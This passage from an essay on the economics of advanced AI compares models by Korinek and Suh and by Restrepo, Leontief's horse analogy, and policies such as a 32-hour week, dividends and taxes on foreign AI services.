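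The last column contains the best economic argument for shorter hours under advanced AI. When machines can do most tasks but people must still do the rest, a general cut in hours makes labour scarce again, and hourly pay rises by more than hours fall. When machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, output drops by about 3 per cent and the owners of capital bear the loss. But this works only in a narrow range. Once machines can do 95 per cent of tasks, shorter hours just mean less pay. The calculation also leaves out that owners might invest less or move their capital abroad.

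Korinek and Suh also let capital grow, since automation makes investment more profitable. Pay then depends on whether investment keeps pace with automation. They simulate four possible futures, starting from a labour share of 66 per cent:

| Scenario | Progress in automation | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rises roughly in line with output, by about 2% a year |
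| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses before year 20 |
| AGI in five years | Machines can do everything after five years | Collapses after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapses, then starts to recover around year 9 |

With the starting values used, a collapse means a pay cut of about 64 per cent. In the two AGI scenarios, the labour share then falls towards zero as capital keeps growing.

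The burst of automation in the model is probably the closest match to AI that does most intellectual work while robots lag behind. Everyone in the model accepts whatever pay is on offer, so nobody is unemployed. The problem during those nine years is low pay, and sharing out the hours differently wouldn't raise it unless hours were cut enough to make labour scarce.

The results depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check yet, above all on how many very hard tasks there are. Korinek and Suh find that automating research as well could make pay grow again after it collapses. Shortages of land or minerals could make pay fall even under business as usual.

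### Restrepo's model of an economy with abundant computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about pay but expects the labour share to fall to zero. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. He uses the term "bottleneck work" for work that has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy or running logistics. He calls the rest, which may include hospitality and design, "supplementary" because the economy can grow without more of it.

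In his model, AI takes on all the bottleneck work, in some cases alongside people. It may never take over some supplementary work, because the computing is more valuable elsewhere. But the cost of computing limits pay even in jobs that AI never takes over. If the computing needed to do an hour of a designer's work costs $30, no employer will pay the designer more than $30 for that hour. Output keeps growing as computing grows, but pay does not, so nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing.

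In Restrepo's model, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI, because otherwise some of them could set up an economy without AI and return to their old pay. However, his starting point is an economy with no computing at all. Today's workers already use computers and other machines, which a group that set up on its own would have to buy. In Korinek and Suh's model, likewise, pay at 95 per cent automation is no lower than with no automation, but it is far below its peak. Restrepo's result therefore doesn't rule out a large pay cut from today's level, and he expects some groups of workers to lose even if workers' total pay doesn't fall.

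His own figures suggest that the labour share would take a long time to disappear. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second and all the world's computers at 10²¹, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Even if computing power doubled every year, matching eight billion brains would take roughly 16 to 23 years. But the estimate for computers dates from 2023, and AI may need much less computing power than a brain for a lot of office work.

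A shortage of computing would also make the change more gradual, because firms could automate only as much work as their computers could handle. If computing is plentiful and firms are only waiting for AI to learn a skill, pay can drop suddenly. Restrepo finds that it always does when AI masters the last task that only a particular group of workers could do.

### Leontief's horses

In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the Nobel prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would become less important in production, just as farm horses had until tractors replaced them all.

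The comparison also exposes a weakness in arguments based on productivity. Leontief (1979) pointed out in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that the harvest per horse rose steadily while tractors were replacing horses. If a farm grows 1,000 tonnes of grain with ten horses and later grows the same amount with two horses and a tractor, output per horse has risen fivefold, even though the farmer may soon not need the last two. Supporters of the 32-hour bill cite the growth in output per hour since 1979 to argue that workers have earned a shorter week. That may be fair, but the growth doesn't show that employers value an extra hour of work more.

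Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes another of Leontief's points, that a farmer couldn't have put off buying a tractor by feeding the horses less. Similarly, cutting office workers' pay may not keep software from replacing them.

Unlike horses, people can retrain and buy a share in the business. Leontief himself wrote that "human beings are not horses" and that people can reason and vote. Conversable Economist adds that Leontief paid little attention to the new industries that technology creates, and that the steady rise in unemployment he expected after 1982 didn't happen, although inequality did rise.

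This criticism of the forecast is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the comparison fits AI, because the computers of the 1980s and 1990s still needed people for most mental work. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* concludes more narrowly that the decline of horses disproves any claim that technological unemployment is impossible. It reports that the number of horses in America was 70 per cent below its peak by 1950 and 85 per cent below it by 1960.

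### Why employers might still need people

If AI does 99 per cent of a task and a person has to do the rest, that person can be very valuable. This is the best reason to expect high pay for some workers, and it fits the 60 per cent case above. But if that person's work is expensive, AI companies have a strong reason to automate it. In Restrepo's model, a bottleneck like this protects workers only until AI can remove it.

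Another reply, from trade theory, is that even if AI is better than people at everything, it could be most useful where its lead is largest, leaving other tasks to people. Susskind's *What Will Remain for People to Do* gives the example of Lionel Messi, who shouldn't give up football to knit even if he were the world's fastest knitter. Susskind accepts the argument but points out that it only guarantees there will be something for people to do, and they may not earn enough from it to live on.

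Customers may also want a person to do the work. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet people still watch humans play, and diners have felt cheated when a restaurant's coffee came from a capsule machine. If output rose fivefold and people spent a fifth of their income on services provided by people, that spending would equal today's entire national income and could support a lot of well-paid work.

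But it depends on tastes that may change, and professionals tend to overestimate how much clients want them personally. In an interview with Fitch, Susskind recalled that accountants often told him clients came for the personal touch. He told them that clients came to get their taxes done. People may insist on a human judge for moral reasons, but few people work as judges.

New tasks provided work for displaced workers after earlier waves of automation, and AI has already created some, such as checking its output. Korinek and Suh doubt that new tasks will keep providing work for people, because new jobs mostly recombine old skills. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, involves deciding what you want, reading the answer and judging whether it is good enough. AI that already has those skills could do the new job as soon as it appeared.

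Firms also don't adopt every machine that works. Susskind notes that robots can fold laundry, but cleaners are cheaper. The high cost of machines protects office workers less, since a firm can try out software without buying a robot or rebuilding a factory. Even where AI stays too expensive to use, its price limits what an employer will pay a person.

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen expects many human jobs to remain and people to have more leisure in total, although he says AI has made him work harder.

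### What employment and pay show so far

AI's abilities have grown much faster than its measured effect on jobs. AI now writes software, drafts legal arguments and analyses data, often with little help. Yet the evidence on employment still fits AI doing part of a job better than AI doing all of it. The Danish chatbot study, for example, found almost no effect on pay or hours.

The clearest warning sign that AI may be displacing workers is the fall in early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI. This could happen if AI took over the simpler tasks that juniors used to do, but the Danish study didn't link the fall to employers' own use of chatbots.

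Pay is still far above the cost of software. The typical non-union computer worker in the United States earned about $51 an hour in 2025, assuming a 40-hour week. If AI could already do their whole job for $5 an hour, that gap should have shrunk quickly.

This is decent evidence that employers still needed programmers in 2025, but much weaker evidence about 2027, because some of the best data end in 2024 and AI has improved a great deal since then. In the models, pay can also rise until shortly before it collapses, so high pay today is not evidence that it will last.

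### Sharing income or sharing hours

If pay shrinks to a small part of national income, sharing hours divides up only that part. Suppose AI doubles output in the country above to $200 billion and cuts the labour share to 10 per cent. Total pay falls from $66 billion to $20 billion, however the country divides the work. A tax of about 26 per cent on the other $180 billion would raise enough to replace the lost $46 billion.

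Susskind therefore treats the distribution of income as the central economic problem. Most people get their income from a job, and in *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) asks how society can share its wealth if jobs no longer do this well. He told Fitch that governments should buy valuable capital on behalf of their citizens, as Norway and Alaska do through public funds. He also supports a basic income in return for contributing to society, for example by caring for others. Restrepo suggests a universal income or public ownership of computing.

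Money is also easier to move between people than work is. In another lecture, Susskind (2026) describes people who can't or won't take the available jobs because they have the wrong skills, live in the wrong place or feel the work isn't for them. A laid-off paralegal in Ohio can't take over eight hours a week from an electrician in Texas, but can receive part of the tax that the electrician's employer pays.

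Income payments have drawbacks too. Some people would no longer feel that others need their work, which is what Restrepo's title refers to. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about citizens who depend on the state also applies to these payments.

Few of these writers want income payments alone. Susskind's plan also includes shorter hours and higher wages during the transition, according to strategy+business' *A brave new workless world*. In 1979 Leontief proposed a steadily shorter week and payments to protect family income. He thought markets would no longer shorten hours by themselves because machines had become so good at replacing workers. The economist Felix FitzRoy proposes a four-day week, tax reform and a basic income.

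There is a good case for combining shorter hours with a dividend while AI can do only part of most jobs. Someone who earns $1,000 for 40 hours and receives a $200 weekly dividend can move to 32 hours at the same hourly rate and still have $1,000. The employer's hourly cost doesn't rise, which avoids the main problem with France's 35-hour week. Many people might choose shorter hours without a law, since the dividend raises their income, as a pay rise would, but doesn't increase the wages they lose by taking an hour off. Paying the dividend to 130 million full-time American workers would cost about $1.35 trillion a year, between 4 and 5 per cent of GDP.

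Leontief's example was an Iowa farm family that went from a 75- or 80-hour week to a much shorter one. They earned little more from their labour than fifty years before, but they owned the machines. Conversable Economist objects that about nine in ten of their neighbours had left farming. The family gained free time because it owned capital, and most office workers do not own AI capital.

### Less time to adjust

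American farming also shows how much the speed of change matters. Agriculture's share of American workers fell from 25–30 per cent in the early 1930s to 2–3 per cent fifty years later, or about half a percentage point a year. If AI displaced the same share of workers in ten years, the rate would be five times as high.

How fast an occupation disappears matters because people retire. If workers' ages are spread evenly over a 40-year career, an occupation can disappear over 40 years without layoffs, as long as nobody new joins. If it disappears in ten years, only a quarter of its workers reach retirement in time. The other three-quarters have to find other work, and many will have spent years learning skills that employers no longer pay for.

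Change can also speed up after a slow start. In 1940 a majority of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, while only 5 per cent had a tractor and no horses or mules. Twenty years later the horses were nearly gone. Slow adoption of AI in offices so far is therefore weak evidence about the pace of adoption over the next decade.

Laws on working hours also take time. The 32-hour bill would need about four years to take full effect, and in Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario pay collapses after three years. A government could try to slow automation instead. In the paper's 20-year scenario, slowing automation from year 14 keeps pay growing, with little loss of output at first. But the country eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had, and its government would face growing pressure to drop the limits.

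### Competition from AI services abroad

British mill owners and supporters of the American thirty-hour bill worried about competition from foreign goods, which had to come by ship through a port. An AI service can reach a customer in another country in less than a second, without freight charges or customs inspection. For most of the time since 1998, World Trade Organization members have also agreed not to charge duties on electronic transmissions.

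Suppose a country adopts a 32-hour week at full pay, and its bookkeeping firms have to charge $50 an hour. A foreign company uses AI to provide the same service for $8. The law applies to the domestic firms' staff, but the foreign company has no staff in the country and may have hardly any elsewhere. An international agreement on hours, like the eight-hour convention of 1919, wouldn't close the price gap, because limits on working hours don't apply to software.

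Companies have moved office work abroad for decades, but they had to find and train people there, and wages rose as demand grew. AI companies can add capacity wherever they can get chips and electricity. But a court may still accept filings only from locally licensed lawyers, privacy laws may keep medical records in the country, and clients may want someone they can sue. These barriers protect lawyers and doctors better than they protect programmers or designers.

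The same problem affects plans to redistribute income. A country that buys most of its AI from abroad can't easily tax the seller's profits, which may be recorded in another country. It can still tax the sale, as many countries already do by charging value added tax on foreign digital services. In the bookkeeping example, a 25 per cent tax on the $8 service would raise $2 an hour and leave the service far cheaper than the $50 alternative. The displaced bookkeepers could receive that money, but it would replace only a small part of their former pay.
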